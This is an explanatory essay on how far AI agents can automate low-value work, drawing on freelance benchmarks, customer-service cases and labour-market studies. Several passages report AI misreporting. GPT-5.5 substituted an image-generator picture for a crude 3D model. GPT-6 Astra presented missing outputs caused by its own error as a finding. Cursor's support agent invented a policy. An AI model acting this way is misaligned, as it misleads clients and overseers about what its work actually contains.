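*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) collected 240 projects in 23 fields, including architecture, animation, product design and data analysis. Most came from freelancers on Upwork, a website where clients hire people for single jobs. The median project cost $200 and took 11.5 hours, but a few very large projects raised the averages to about $600 and 29 hours. An AI agent received the client's brief and files, and three judges compared its work with the freelancer's. The agent succeeded if at least two judges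 thought a reasonable client would accept its work as at least equal to the freelancer's.

In October 2025 the best agent, Manus, succeeded on six projects (2.5%). By February 2026 Claude Opus 4.6 had reached about 4%. In July Claude Fable 5 scored 16.1%, according to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*, but that score covered only the 218 projects assessed before the US government restricted access to the model. Its final score was 15.8%, or 38 projects. Fable 5 still leads the ranking on Scale AI's *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* page, which lists none of the models released since.

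Part of the improvement came from better working conditions. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, note that the first agents had only an hour per project and lacked much of the relevant software. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that agents in the July tests had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional applications, and a second agent that criticised the work until it approved it or the money ran out. But better conditions alone did not achieve much, since Claude Opus 4.5 also had far more time than the first agents and scored under 4%.

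### Whether cheap projects are easier to automate

A firm that plans to automate its low-value work presumably expects that work to be the easiest to automate. The low average prices of the first projects that agents completed seem to support this, but half of all the projects cost $200 or less, so a handful chosen at random would often have a low average too. The freelancers had earned $1,720 for the six projects that Manus completed, or $287 each, less than half the average price. The other five agents' successes averaged between $105 and $295.

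The July results provide better evidence. The Center for AI Safety grouped the projects by how long the freelancers had taken and found that longer projects were no harder for AI; if anything, the success rate rose slightly. Brand and Burnham note that hours and pay are closely related in this benchmark, so higher-paid projects are probably no harder either. Current models can finish in minutes some digital art and programming that would take a person hours, but they can't reliably transcribe music or test a fast-moving game, tasks a professional does quickly. A firm that ranks its work by price and automates the lowest-priced projects first will therefore start with some that AI can't do reliably.

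A low price also leaves little money for failed attempts. Suppose a firm lets AI try each project, has somebody check the result, and hires a freelancer if it isn't good enough. This saves money only if

a + v < p × F

where a is the cost of the attempt, v is the cost of the check, p is the chance that the result is acceptable, and F is the freelancer's fee. With a 15.8% success rate and a $200 fee, the right-hand side is $31.60. The judges in the original study took about 11 minutes per project, which would cost $3.80 at $20 an hour, so the attempt would have to cost less than about $28. The July tests allowed Fable 5 to spend up to $150. On a $600 project, the right-hand side rises to $95.

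A firm can improve these odds by learning what AI does well. If half of its AI-made logos are acceptable and an acceptable logo is worth $200, it can justify spending up to $100 on making and checking each one. It can also use a cheaper model, though this may lower the success rate. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) remark in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* that Fable 5.2 is already too expensive for many tasks. The best model's score may therefore overstate the results a firm will get on work that doesn't justify that model's price.

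### Missing instructions or missing skill

The critics expect automation to fail where instructions have gaps. The Remote Labor Index is a poor test of this because Mazeika and colleagues removed most of the gaps by asking freelancers for any missing information and excluding projects that needed conversation with the client. A person had also completed every project, so an agent that failed usually lacked skill rather than instructions.

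Many of the failures were basic. Of the work the first agents submitted, 17.6% had corrupted files and 35.7% was incomplete, such as a video that lasted eight seconds instead of eight minutes. Scale AI describes an agent that was asked to change the cut of the diamond in a client's picture of a ring. The agent ignored the picture and produced two new rings that didn't match each other.

The most common fault, poor quality, affected 45.6% of the work and is harder to classify. Some drawings were simple shapes that looked like a child's work. Clients don't think to rule that out because a professional illustrator already knows not to do it, just as a person carrying boxes knows to avoid the vase. Mazeika and colleagues found that work could meet a detailed list of criteria and still be unprofessional, so they asked the judges for an overall verdict instead.

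The judges agreed with one another 94.4% of the time, but this is weak evidence that people share a standard they can't write down, because nearly all the work failed. Two judges who each accepted 3% of the work at random would agree about 94% of the time (0.97² + 0.03²). Mazeika and colleagues expect agreement to fall as the agents improve.

AI could not reliably replace the human judges. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge and adjusted it to match people's overall acceptance rate for earlier AI models. The AI judge then accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while human judges accepted 6.3%. In one project, GPT-5.5 had to redesign a bathroom and deliver realistic pictures of its 3D model. The 3D model was crude, so GPT-5.5 made an attractive picture with an image generator instead. A judge had to open and inspect the 3D file to notice this, and AI judges are as bad at using such software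 as the agents they assess. The AI judge ranked the AI models in nearly the right order, so it could help a firm choose a supplier, but not decide whether to accept a particular piece of work.

A benchmark from the University of California, Berkeley, also suggests that skill is the main problem. For *Agents' Last Exam*, Sun, Han and colleagues (2026) worked with more than 250 experts to turn the experts' past projects into 1,490 tasks across 55 fields. They accepted only tasks with checkable results. For example, "Design an RPG game with monsters" was too vague, but reproducing an existing game was acceptable. The best agent, OpenAI's Codex running GPT-5.5, fully completed 24% of the 152 public tasks. It earned 64.7% of the marks on the easiest group but fully completed only 38.1% of those tasks, and it fully completed none of the hardest group.

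Sun and colleagues also classified the failures of another agent, Claude Code running Opus 4.7. In about three quarters of them, the agent had misunderstood the task or chosen the wrong approach, mostly because it lacked specialist knowledge. Agents often wrote their own quick program where an expert would have used the field's standard software.

These failures support premise 3, but they have a different cause from the one the critics give. The cause affects how long the problem is likely to last. Training can teach a model how architects work, but it can't teach it a preference that a client has never expressed.

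### What high scores would prove

AI does much better on shorter pieces of office work, mostly research and writing. The 1,320 tasks in OpenAI's GDPval benchmark come from 44 occupations and take people about seven hours each. By February 2026, experts preferred GPT-5.2 Pro's work to a professional's in 60% of comparisons and rated the two equal in another 14%. Mercor's APEX-Agents benchmark has 480 tasks in investment banking, consulting and corporate law. The best score at that time was 30%, although these tasks take people only about two hours each.

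| Benchmark | Kind of work | Average human time | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval | Tasks from 44 occupations | 7 hours | 74% (February 2026) |
| APEX-Agents | Banking, consulting and law | 2 hours | 30% (February 2026) |
| Agents' Last Exam | Specialist computer work in 55 fields | Hours to weeks | 24% (June 2026) |
| Remote Labor Index | Freelance projects in 23 fields | 29 hours | 15.8% (July 2026) |

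Newer models have probably exceeded the February scores. The percentages are not directly comparable, because the benchmarks define success differently and Mercor's experts deliberately made their tasks hard for AI. APEX-Agents also mixes the necessary documents with duplicates, half-finished work and files about other clients, while GDPval supplies only what the task requires.

Brand and Burnham argue that even perfect benchmark scores would not show that AI can do whole jobs. In all three benchmarks they reviewed, which did not include Agents' Last Exam, the agent gets one set of instructions and delivers one result. It can't ask what the client meant or revise its work after an objection, and it doesn't have to consider the company's other policies and plans. Brand and Burnham expect people in these professions to spend less time producing work and more time delegating and checking it,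 as programmers already do. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job* adds that AI reached parity with experts on GDPval while its economic effects remained muted.

This criticism matters less for automating low-value work than for automating jobs, because many low-value tasks are self-contained. One GDPval task, answering an email about a US government savings plan, is much like a support desk request. But the benchmark's tasks are well defined and come from honest customers, like the desk's 980 ordinary requests, so a system could score 100% on them and still reset a password for a thief.

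### Epoch AI's attempt to automate itself

Epoch AI avoided some of these limitations by testing models on work its own staff do regularly, such as planning research and designing graphics. The models had to find the background information and use the same tools as the staff. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, October 2026) reported that the best two models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the criteria on average. Epoch AI would have rejected or revised every piece of work.

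In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran a small experiment on other AI models but set their output length limit too low, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then reported the missing answers as an important finding about the models, and a reader of the report might well have believed it. Fable 5.1 saw many examples of Epoch's graphics but still put far too much into a chart, while a human designer made a simple one. The models were generally better at well-defined work, such as programming and data analysis.

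In Hong's November test, which included newer models, Fable 5.2 met 82% of the criteria and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two score about the same on Epoch's index of standard benchmarks. The models tended to keep their first attempt, reuse existing ideas and miss the most important findings. They also preferred their own work to better work by people, which would be a serious fault in an AI reviewer.

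No model met the standard for employees on any task, but two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre. The contractor may be the fairer comparison for low-value work, because a firm that would otherwise outsource it only needs AI to do as well as the contractor.

Epoch's staff also now partly automate basic chart-making, a low-value task. Hong and colleagues dropped it from the test because Fable 5.1 usually produces an acceptable chart on the first attempt. Checking whether a simple chart looks right takes seconds, so full replacement would save little more time, although errors in the underlying data take longer to find.

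Hong and colleagues expect AI to reach the required standard on more tasks over time. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026), the MIT study that Krass describes, found broad, gradual progress. It used more than 60,000 evaluations by experienced workers, covering over 6,000 text-based tasks.

### Companies that use Claude

Tests measure what AI can do under set conditions, but firms also have to fit it into their existing work. Anthropic's *Working with AI* is based on 66 interviews at 58 companies. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Isn't Firing People Yet* that the companies included law firms, hedge funds, manufacturers, trucking companies and publishers, and that the researchers chose them for variety. The interviews therefore can't show what share of firms have automated a given kind of work.

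Some companies automated work from the top down, while others encouraged employees to experiment. Interviewees said the most valuable uses often required a company to reorganise roles around AI, much as AT&T had to reorganise its business around mechanical switching. In *The underlying approach was to shift people's jobs toward the tasks*, Cawley (2026) describes how companies moved people towards work that AI cannot yet do. This automates jobs only partially, even if AI takes over some of their tasks completely.

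Cawley also reports that employees can feel watched when their leaders push AI. This may make automation harder, because employees are the only source for much of what a system needs to learn about exceptions, and those who expect the system to replace them have little reason to share it.

Contractors, especially those abroad, felt the effects first, according to Faisal. Firms often give contractors work that is easy to describe and hand over, and such work is also easier to give to an AI system. Ending a contract is also easier than dismissing an employee.

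### Customer service

When people talk about automating low-value work, they are most often thinking of customer service. It involves huge numbers of similar requests, and firms have years of records to train a system on. Firms usually measure success by the share of requests the system closes without a person, but this can be much larger than the share of work it saves.

Suppose 1,000 requests take staff an average of 15 minutes each, or 250 hours. An AI system closes 700 of them, mostly simple ones that would have taken staff ten minutes each. The other 300 are harder and take staff 133 hours. If one in five customers whose requests the AI closed comes back, staff spend another 35 hours on those 140 requests, at 15 minutes each. The firm can report that AI closed 70% of requests, but its staff still work 168 hours, so it has saved only about a third of the labour.

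An AI agent's resolution rate can include customers who gave up. The software company Intercom charges $0.99 for each request that its AI agent, Fin, resolves. It counts a request as resolved if the customer confirms that the answer helped or leaves without asking for more help. Many of those who leave have what they need, but others have gone to a competitor or decided that a $10 refund isn't worth the effort. When customers give up on a refund, the business using Fin saves money at their expense.

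Klarna, a Swedish payments company, is a well-known example of both the success and the limits of AI in customer service. In February 2024 it announced that its AI assistant had handled two thirds of its customer service chats in the first month, which it called the work of 700 full-time staff. The average time to resolve a problem fell from 11 minutes to under two, and repeat enquiries fell by 25%. In May 2025 its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, said the company had put too much emphasis on cost and that quality had suffered. Klarna began recruiting people again so that customers could always reach a person.

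Many commentators took this as proof that AI had failed, but Klarna kept the assistant, and in November 2025 it said that the assistant was doing the work of 853 staff. Klarna had found that it still needed people for some requests. This supports the critics' conclusion about full replacement, but the assistant still took over the other requests, which people used to answer.

Commonwealth Bank of Australia misjudged how much work a new voice system would save. In 2025 it announced 45 job cuts, saying the system had reduced the number of calls. The staff's union said calls were increasing and managers were offering overtime. The bank reversed the decision and apologised, admitting it had not properly considered whether it still needed the roles.

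Salesforce, one of the leading sellers of AI agents for customer service, still had thousands of people answering its own customers after the cuts Benioff described.

AI can also help support staff without taking over any of their requests. Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond (2025) studied 5,172 agents at a software company that gave them a system to suggest replies. The system raised the number of problems an agent solved per hour by 15% on average, and by more for less experienced agents. It had learned from past conversations what the best agents did, including habits nobody had written down. This is good evidence that learned systems can pick up tacit skill, but an agent still read each suggestion and decided whether to send it.

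#### What the mistakes cost

Some mistakes in customer service are cheap. In 2022 Air Canada's chatbot told a customer that he could claim a bereavement discount after his trip, which the airline's policy did not allow. In 2024 a tribunal ordered the airline to pay him about C$812. Paying several such claims a year would cost an airline much less than having somebody check every answer.

The loss can be larger if a system repeats a mistake. In April 2025 a fault in the programming tool Cursor logged some customers out when they switched computers. The company's AI support agent told people who wrote in that a new policy allowed only one device per subscription. There was no such policy, but customers shared the answer online and some cancelled. A human employee who misunderstood the fault would probably have misled only a few customers before a colleague noticed. A firm estimating what is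 at stake in a request therefore needs to consider how many other customers will get the same wrong answer.

#### The position in 2026

The Remote Labor Index excludes customer service because it requires conversation with customers. Two other benchmarks suggest that agents still struggle with more complicated customer service requests. In July, Artificial Analysis (2026) tested agents on multi-step work in business software, including customer service, personnel and IT support. Fable 5 came first with 51%, followed by Gemini 3.5 Flash with 50%. Flash is one of Google's cheaper models, so a firm may lose little by not paying for the best model for this kind of work.

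Zapier's *AutomationBench AI benchmark leaderboard* includes newer models. Each task takes place in a small simulated company, and the score depends only on the data the agent leaves behind. An agent that tells a customer it has changed an address without changing it fails. Gemini 4 Carbon had the best score on support tasks, 46%, while the best score on finance tasks was 65%. Zapier sells automation software, so it has an interest in the subject, but these scores are not favorable to the technology.

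The benchmarks contain many difficult, multi-step tasks, while many real customers only want to know where their parcel is, so neither score means that AI would mishandle half of an ordinary firm's requests. The benchmarks do show that support tasks vary widely in difficulty and that agents can't yet handle all of them.

### Microtasks and small freelance jobs

Microtasks are even cheaper than support requests. On websites such as Amazon's Mechanical Turk, people earn a few cents for labelling an image or deciding whether a comment is about politics. In 2023 Fabrizio Gilardi, Meysam Alizadeh and Maël Kubli compared how accurately ChatGPT and such workers classified tweets and news articles. ChatGPT was about 25 percentage points more accurate on average and cost roughly a thirtieth as much.

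In 2023, Veniamin Veselovsky, Manoel Horta Ribeiro and Robert West asked people on the same website to summarise medical abstracts, and estimated that between 33% and 46% of them had used a language model. Only 44 people took part, but the study shows that much of this work can be automated without the customer knowing. The customer still pays a person, who may do little more than pass on the model's answer.

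Small freelance jobs fall between microtasks and the larger projects in the Remote Labor Index. *AI-Driven Transformation of Platform Work* (Latif, 2026) examines four kinds of online freelancing: writing, virtual assistance, transcription, and web and software development. It treats these as distinct from repetitive clickwork such as image tagging. Its model separately estimates how much AI will change each task and how much that change threatens workers' livelihoods. The model predicts large changes in all four occupations but a smaller threat to livelihoods, partly because AI also speeds up the unpaid work that takes up much of a freelancer's time.

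Latif surveyed 52 freelancers in Nairobi, Kenya, and interviewed 20. They reported that AI had changed how they did their tasks and that competition had intensified. How worried they were about losing work depended partly on whether they had adapted their skills and learned to use AI well. The sample is small, comes from one city, and may have missed people who had already left freelancing. Still, these freelancers appear to be automating parts of their own work while remaining responsible for the result.

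### Streams that already run without people

Some streams of work meet the definition of full replacement. YouTube has generated captions automatically since 2009, and nobody at the company reads them before they appear. Email providers filter spam without an employee looking at each message. Some software teams also merge dependency updates automatically.

Mistakes in these streams are usually minor or easy to reverse. A viewer can guess the right word from the rest of the sentence, and a programmer can go back to a package's previous version. Recipients also correct some mistakes themselves, such as by retrieving a message from the spam folder. Nobody pays them for this, so the firm's costs don't include it. When a mistake would matter more, people often return to the work. A court that needs a trial record, for example, will usually want somebody to check the transcript.

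Full replacement can include work that people weren't doing before. There were never enough typists to caption every video on YouTube, and nobody would have paid them to do it. Automation made captioning cheap enough to do, and it also made it practical to do the small repairs at Anthropic that people used to put off.

The password reset itself is another example, and it doesn't need AI. On most websites, a customer who has forgotten a password clicks a link, and the software sends a message to the email address on record. The software offers no way to argue for an exception, so even a convincing thief can't reset the password without access to the customer's email. Because the firm has removed most of the exceptions by limiting what the system can do, it can let the system handle requests unattended. As with fingerprint sign-in, the few customers who can't use the automatic route still end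 up at the support desk.

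## What is left of jobs when low-value tasks are automated

In May 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, said that if AI automates 90% of a job, "everyone does the 10 percent of the job". He meant that the last tenth could grow to fill the working day and that people would get far more done. The economist Joshua Gans, in *The Last Ten Per Cent*, replied that this is only one possibility. A lawyer who no longer has to review routine documents may spend the time on strategy, serve clients better and attract more of them. But there may also be less legal work and fewer lawyers doing it.

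Much depends on demand. If AI takes over 90% of the work on each case, one person can handle ten times as many cases, so the number of jobs stays the same only if customers want ten times as many. The price elasticity of demand, ε, measures how strongly purchases respond to price. Suppose that wages are a firm's only cost, the AI is free, and customers get the whole saving. The price then falls to a tenth of what it was, and if ε is constant,

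Jobs after ÷ jobs before = 10^(ε − 1)

If ε is 1, employment doesn't change. If it is 1.5, employment roughly triples, and if it is 0.5, about two thirds of the jobs disappear. On the support desk, ε is close to zero because customers need a fixed number of password resets. Nine in ten jobs there would therefore disappear, even though the critics would be right that AI had not fully replaced the work.

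Cash machines took over part of bank tellers' work, but the number of tellers barely fell at first. The economist James Bessen found that a branch in a typical American city needed 20 tellers in 1988 and only 13 in 2004, largely because of cash machines. This made branches cheaper to run, and banks opened 43% more of them in cities, which offset most of the lost jobs. The number of tellers fell later, when customers began to bank online and needed branches less.

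### When the remaining work gets more attention

The calculation above assumes that people do the last tenth of the job exactly as they did before. Gans and Goldfarb (2026), in *O-Ring Automation*, drop that assumption. Their model takes its name from the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. The economist Michael Kremer used the accident in 1993 to illustrate production in which one bad step can ruin the whole product. The qualities of the tasks therefore multiply instead of adding up:

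Q = q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ

Imas, in *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, explains how the model works. A worker has h hours to divide among n tasks, and each hour spent on a task adds a to its quality. With no automation, the best plan is to spend the same time on each, so output is (ah/n)ⁿ. The firm can also rent a machine that does a task at a fixed quality, θ. If machines do k of the tasks, the worker divides the same hours among the rest, and output is

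Q = θᵏ × (ah / (n − k))ⁿ⁻ᵏ

Suppose an account manager spends six hours a day on three tasks: gathering figures, writing reports and advising clients (the numbers are made up). If a is 1, spending two hours on each gives an output of 2 × 2 × 2 = 8. The table shows what happens as machines take over these tasks.

| Tasks automated | Hours for each remaining task | Output if θ = 1 | Output if θ = 2 | Output if θ = 6 |
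|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| 1 | 3 | 9 | 18 | 54 |
| 2 | 6 | 6 | 24 | 216 |
| 3 | – | 1 | 8 | 216 |

A machine with a quality of 2 gathers the figures no better than the account manager did, but output still rises from 8 to 18 because the account manager now has three hours for each of the other tasks. Even a machine half as good as the account manager raises output slightly, provided it takes over only one task.

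Gans and Goldfarb derive three results from this "focus" mechanism. Firms can't judge tasks one at a time, because automating one changes the gain from automating another. Firms may also automate several tasks at once, even though the machines improved gradually. If θ is 3, for example, automating one task raises output by 19 and automating two raises it by 46. If each machine rents for the equivalent of 20 units of output, renting one is unprofitable but renting two is profitable. Finally, partial automation can raise workers' income, because the machines make the remaining human tasks more valuable.

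Gans and Goldfarb conclude that exposure indices overstate job losses where tasks depend on each other in this way. These indices add up the tasks in an occupation that AI could do or speed up. A 2023 study estimated that language models could affect at least half the tasks of about 19% of American workers. Imas notes that people often read figures like this as the share of a job that will disappear, although the study made no such claim.

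The model fits advising clients better than low-value work because it assumes that extra time always makes a task better. A password reset that takes an hour is no better than one that takes ten minutes. Automating resets can make a support employee more valuable if the employee spends the saved time on disputed bills or customers who are about to leave, but an employee who only did resets has no other tasks to focus on.

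### When the last human task goes

Once the account manager only advises clients, they spend all six hours on that task and reach a quality of 6. If machines with a quality of 2 took over that task too, output would drop from 24 to 8. The last task is therefore the hardest one to automate profitably. A machine that could have matched the account manager at the start, when they had two hours for advising, is now far below their quality. When a machine comes close to a quality of 6, the firm can save the entire wage by replacing the account manager, and their position changes abruptly. Gans says wages become harder to predict once full automation is a credible threat, since the worker's contribution may be worth more than ever while the firm has a better alternative to paying for it.

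Imas argues that this gives firms a particular reason to automate the last human task in a job. If automating one task costs $10 million, the firm gets back some of its employees' time when the job has 19 other human tasks, but no longer needs the employees when it has none. Imas therefore worries more about lorry drivers and warehouse workers, whose jobs consist of a few core tasks, than about management consultants, although the consultants score higher on exposure indices. A reader commenting on the article concludes that people in jobs with many connected tasks may become steadily more valuable until their employer suddenly doesn't need them.

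This incentive is strong only if the last task keeps many people employed. If the support desk's system hands over exactly the 20 exceptions, automating those too would save only $100 a week, so people would probably keep handling them for years.

### Easy tasks and expert tasks

A firm that automates low-value work usually expects to remove the easy part of its employees' jobs. In *Beyond Job Displacement*, Autor and Thompson argue that this tends to raise pay and reduce employment, while removing the difficult part tends to lower pay and increase employment. They compare two American occupations that both involved a lot of routine work 40 years ago.

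| Occupation | What computers took over | Change in wages | Change in employment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accounting clerks | Filing and basic arithmetic | +39% | −32% |
| Inventory clerks | Tracking stock and calculating prices | −13% | +175% |

Accounting clerks were left with problem-solving and difficult reconciliations, which fewer people could do, so those who could do them earned more. Inventory clerks were left with counting goods and stocking shelves, which many more people could do, and the competition held down their wages.

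Demand must explain some of the difference, since online shopping created a huge number of warehouse jobs. But Autor and Thompson found a similar pattern across 303 occupations between 1980 and 2018. They measured the expertise a task requires by how specialised the vocabulary in its official description is. When an occupation's expertise score rose by one standard deviation, its wages rose by about 18%, whether it had gained or lost tasks overall. Their data end before language models came into use, and the software of that period mostly followed explicit rules.

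If the pattern holds for AI, a support desk that automates its ordinary requests will end up with a few well-paid fraud specialists. Some of the current staff may not qualify for those jobs. Autor and Thompson point out that the people who benefit from new kinds of expertise are usually not the people whose old expertise has lost its value.

A remaining task may also protect somebody else's job. *Endogenous Task Bundling, Skills and Automation* (Gans, 2026) models how firms decide which tasks to group into one job. A job's wage depends on its most expert task, so it is wasteful to give a highly paid person easy work. But if the work is split, whoever takes over has to work out what the previous person did. In this model, a rule that keeps a set of tasks together can preserve the most expert job while eliminating the less expert one. For example, if the law requires a solicitor to approve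 every contract and AI can draft them, the solicitor stays, but the paralegal who used to write the drafts may lose their job.

Whether a task is easy also depends on who does it. Autor and Thompson give the example of proofreading, which is a chore for a professor but a skill that an editorial assistant is paid for. Simple programming is much the same for senior and junior engineers. Automating either task frees the senior person's time but takes away some of the work the junior person is paid to do. Managers who list low-value tasks are likely to judge them from the senior person's position.

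### Low-value work as training

Junior employees learn a good deal from low-value work. Somebody who has answered a few hundred support requests knows what normal ones look like, so they can notice an odd one. They learn where the records are unreliable and which colleague to ask. Because the stakes are usually low, they can also make mistakes without doing much harm. The value of a single request does not include these benefits, so a firm that compares an AI system's price with its staff's wages will leave them out.

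Routine work also helps pay for training. Suppose a trainee earns $50,000 a year and does routine work that would otherwise cost the firm $40,000, so training them costs a net $10,000 a year. If AI can do the same work for $1,000, the trainee saves the firm only that amount, and the net cost rises to $49,000. Once trained, they might be worth $20,000 a year more than their pay. The firm would then need almost five years to recover the cost of two years of training, up from one year before AI. Many employees will have left by then, some of them to competitors that did no training. The economists Luis Garicano and Luis Rayo analysed this exchange of menial work for expertise in a 2025 paper on apprenticeship. AI can undermine the exchange even if everyone agrees that the industry needs experienced people.

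Defenders of automation can reply that juniors will learn by reviewing AI output. They would see far more cases than they could handle themselves, and could ask for an explanation of any of them. The study of support agents by Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond lends this some support. When the system that suggested replies broke down, agents who had been using it still worked faster than they had before they got it, so they had evidently learned something from its suggestions.

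Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin (2026) asked 52 software engineers, most of them junior, to complete a task with a programming library they didn't know. Those who could use an AI assistant finished only slightly faster and scored 50% on a test of what they had learned, compared with 67% for those who worked without it. But people who asked the assistant to explain things did better than people who had it write the code. Anthropic's own engineers were divided about AI in August 2025. It sped up their learning, but some worried about losing deeper technical skill or the ability to supervise the AI.

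The two studies are compatible. The support agents had to decide whether to send each suggestion, and then saw how the customer reacted. An engineer who pastes in working code may never think about it. People probably learn most from reviewing when they have to commit to an answer and then find out whether it was right. Beginners are also badly placed to learn from faulty drafts because they are the most likely to accept them, as the least experienced radiologists in the mammogram experiment did.

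A firm could have juniors answer some requests before seeing the AI's answer. On the support desk, 50 requests a week would take 12.5 hours and cost $250, a small expense if the desk has to train its own fraud specialists. It wouldn't need all 1,000 requests for this, because juniors would stop learning from password resets well before the five hundredth. Training is therefore a reason to reserve a small share of requests for people, but only weakly supports reserving more.

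### Employment of young workers

If firms are automating the work that juniors do, employment of young people should fall in the occupations where AI can do the most. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) tests this using records from ADP, a large American payroll company. It follows the same firms from January 2021 to June 2026, with between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees each month, and sorts occupations into five equal groups by their exposure to language models.

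After ChatGPT came out in November 2022, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups of occupations and grew by about 10% in the other three. Young people's employment in the exposed occupations was therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the others (0.89 ÷ 1.10 = 0.81). Experienced workers showed no comparable gap, and total employment in the most exposed group still grew by 4%. Firms hired fewer young people rather than dismissing more, and many of the companies that Anthropic interviewed also said they were hiring fewer.

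Using data on how people use Claude, Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that employment of young workers fell in occupations where people mainly delegated tasks to it, but showed no similar decline where they mainly worked through tasks with it. The link between delegation and lower employment was strongest at ages 22 to 25 and faded with age. The researchers suggest that AI replaces the codified knowledge people learn from courses and manuals, and complements the tacit knowledge they get from experience. This is consistent with the automation of routine junior tasks, although people may still check the results of tasks they delegate to Claude.

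The study does not show that AI caused the decline, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues say so. Several of their own checks weaken the case:

- Comparing occupations with similar shares of graduates halves the gap between the most and least exposed, from 18 percentage points to nine. The pandemic may have damaged graduates' education. But AI may also be best at what graduates learn, in which case this comparison hides part of its effect.
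- Exposed occupations boomed during the pandemic. Of the 30 points they have since lost relative to the least exposed, about 13 only reversed that boom.
- Between 2022 and 2024 the gap was about 13 points in the ADP data but only two in a large national survey, too small to distinguish from zero.

Remote work is another possible explanation, since juniors are harder to train at a distance and people can often do jobs exposed to AI from home. Lambert and Schindler (2026) found that remote work accounts for much of the apparent effect of AI. But in the ADP data, allowing for it reduces the gap only from 18 points to 15. Higher interest rates explain even less, and the gap kept widening after rates peaked.

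AI has had little visible effect on unemployment so far. TechInformed describes an Anthropic working paper that found no systematic rise in unemployment in the occupations most exposed to AI, but tentative signs of slower hiring at ages 22 to 25. In July 2026 Peter McCrory, who co-wrote the paper, still saw no significant effect on the American labour market, according to Fortune (2026). These findings are compatible with the payroll data, because a graduate who can't find work as a programmer may take a job in a shop or go back to university, and neither counts as unemployment among programmers.

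Evidence from other countries is mixed. In France, permanent hiring of young people has fallen more in AI-exposed occupations since late 2022, but the Banque de France's *Generative AI: the first changes in the labour market are affecting young people* (2026) found no discernible drop in total headcount. This matches the American pattern of firms keeping their staff and recruiting fewer beginners. Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had cut hiring substantially, according to Head Topics' *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline* (2026). Hiring of young Canadians also fell in jobs with little exposure to AI, which suggests a general cause such as a weak economy. AI could still have contributed to the decline, but the Canadian figures give no reason to assume it did.

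These studies compare whole occupations, and an occupation exposed to AI contains difficult tasks as well as trivial ones. None of them tracks low-value work before and after a firm automates it. They are therefore better evidence about who automation harms than about how much low-value work AI has replaced.

### Junior hiring at Anthropic

Anthropic's study of its own staff includes managers' reasons for shifting hiring away from junior employees. Juniors made up 27% of the company's technical hires in early 2025 and 9% in 2026, and their share of all technical staff fell from 21% to 14%. The researchers combined employment records with data on AI use, staff surveys, job interview scorecards and 17 longer interviews with employees, according to Wallstreetcn's Chinese summary, *Anthropic发布内部就业报告* (2026). Teams that relied heavily on Claude found that it could do more and more of their basic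 coding and debugging, and in early 2026 they began to question whether they needed juniors for that work.

These figures are shares of a fast-growing total. Token Runner's *The Missing Junior* (2026) quotes the study as saying that Anthropic tripled in size in a year and was still hiring more technical staff than before. If it had hired three times as many technical people, a fall in the junior share from 27% to 9% would have left the number of juniors hired unchanged. The study therefore shows that juniors gained little from Anthropic's growth, but not whether the company hired fewer of them or how many fewer.

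The managers' answers are the best evidence that AI was responsible for the changes in hiring. In April 2026, roughly one in three managers of machine-learning staff and one in five managers of software engineers reported cutting back on hiring because of AI, according to Token Runner. Most managers said they now looked for different skills, and Wilmers and colleagues found that they put more weight on judgment and independence. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark said the company was recruiting more very experienced people because "the returns on intuition are much greater than before", as The Decoder's *Anthropic doesn't need junior engineers anymore thanks to AI* reports. The O-ring model would predict this for a company where human attention has become the scarce resource.

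But a company that has become famous and rich can also attract experienced engineers who would once have turned it down, and a company that triples in size needs people who can manage the new hires. Managers at an AI company may be quick to credit AI for a decision that had several causes. Few other firms have such easy access to the best models or so many employees who know how to use them.

Anthropic has responded by giving employees shares, tracking which jobs are at risk and moving people into new roles. The study acknowledges that these measures help existing employees but do nothing for the juniors Anthropic did not hire.
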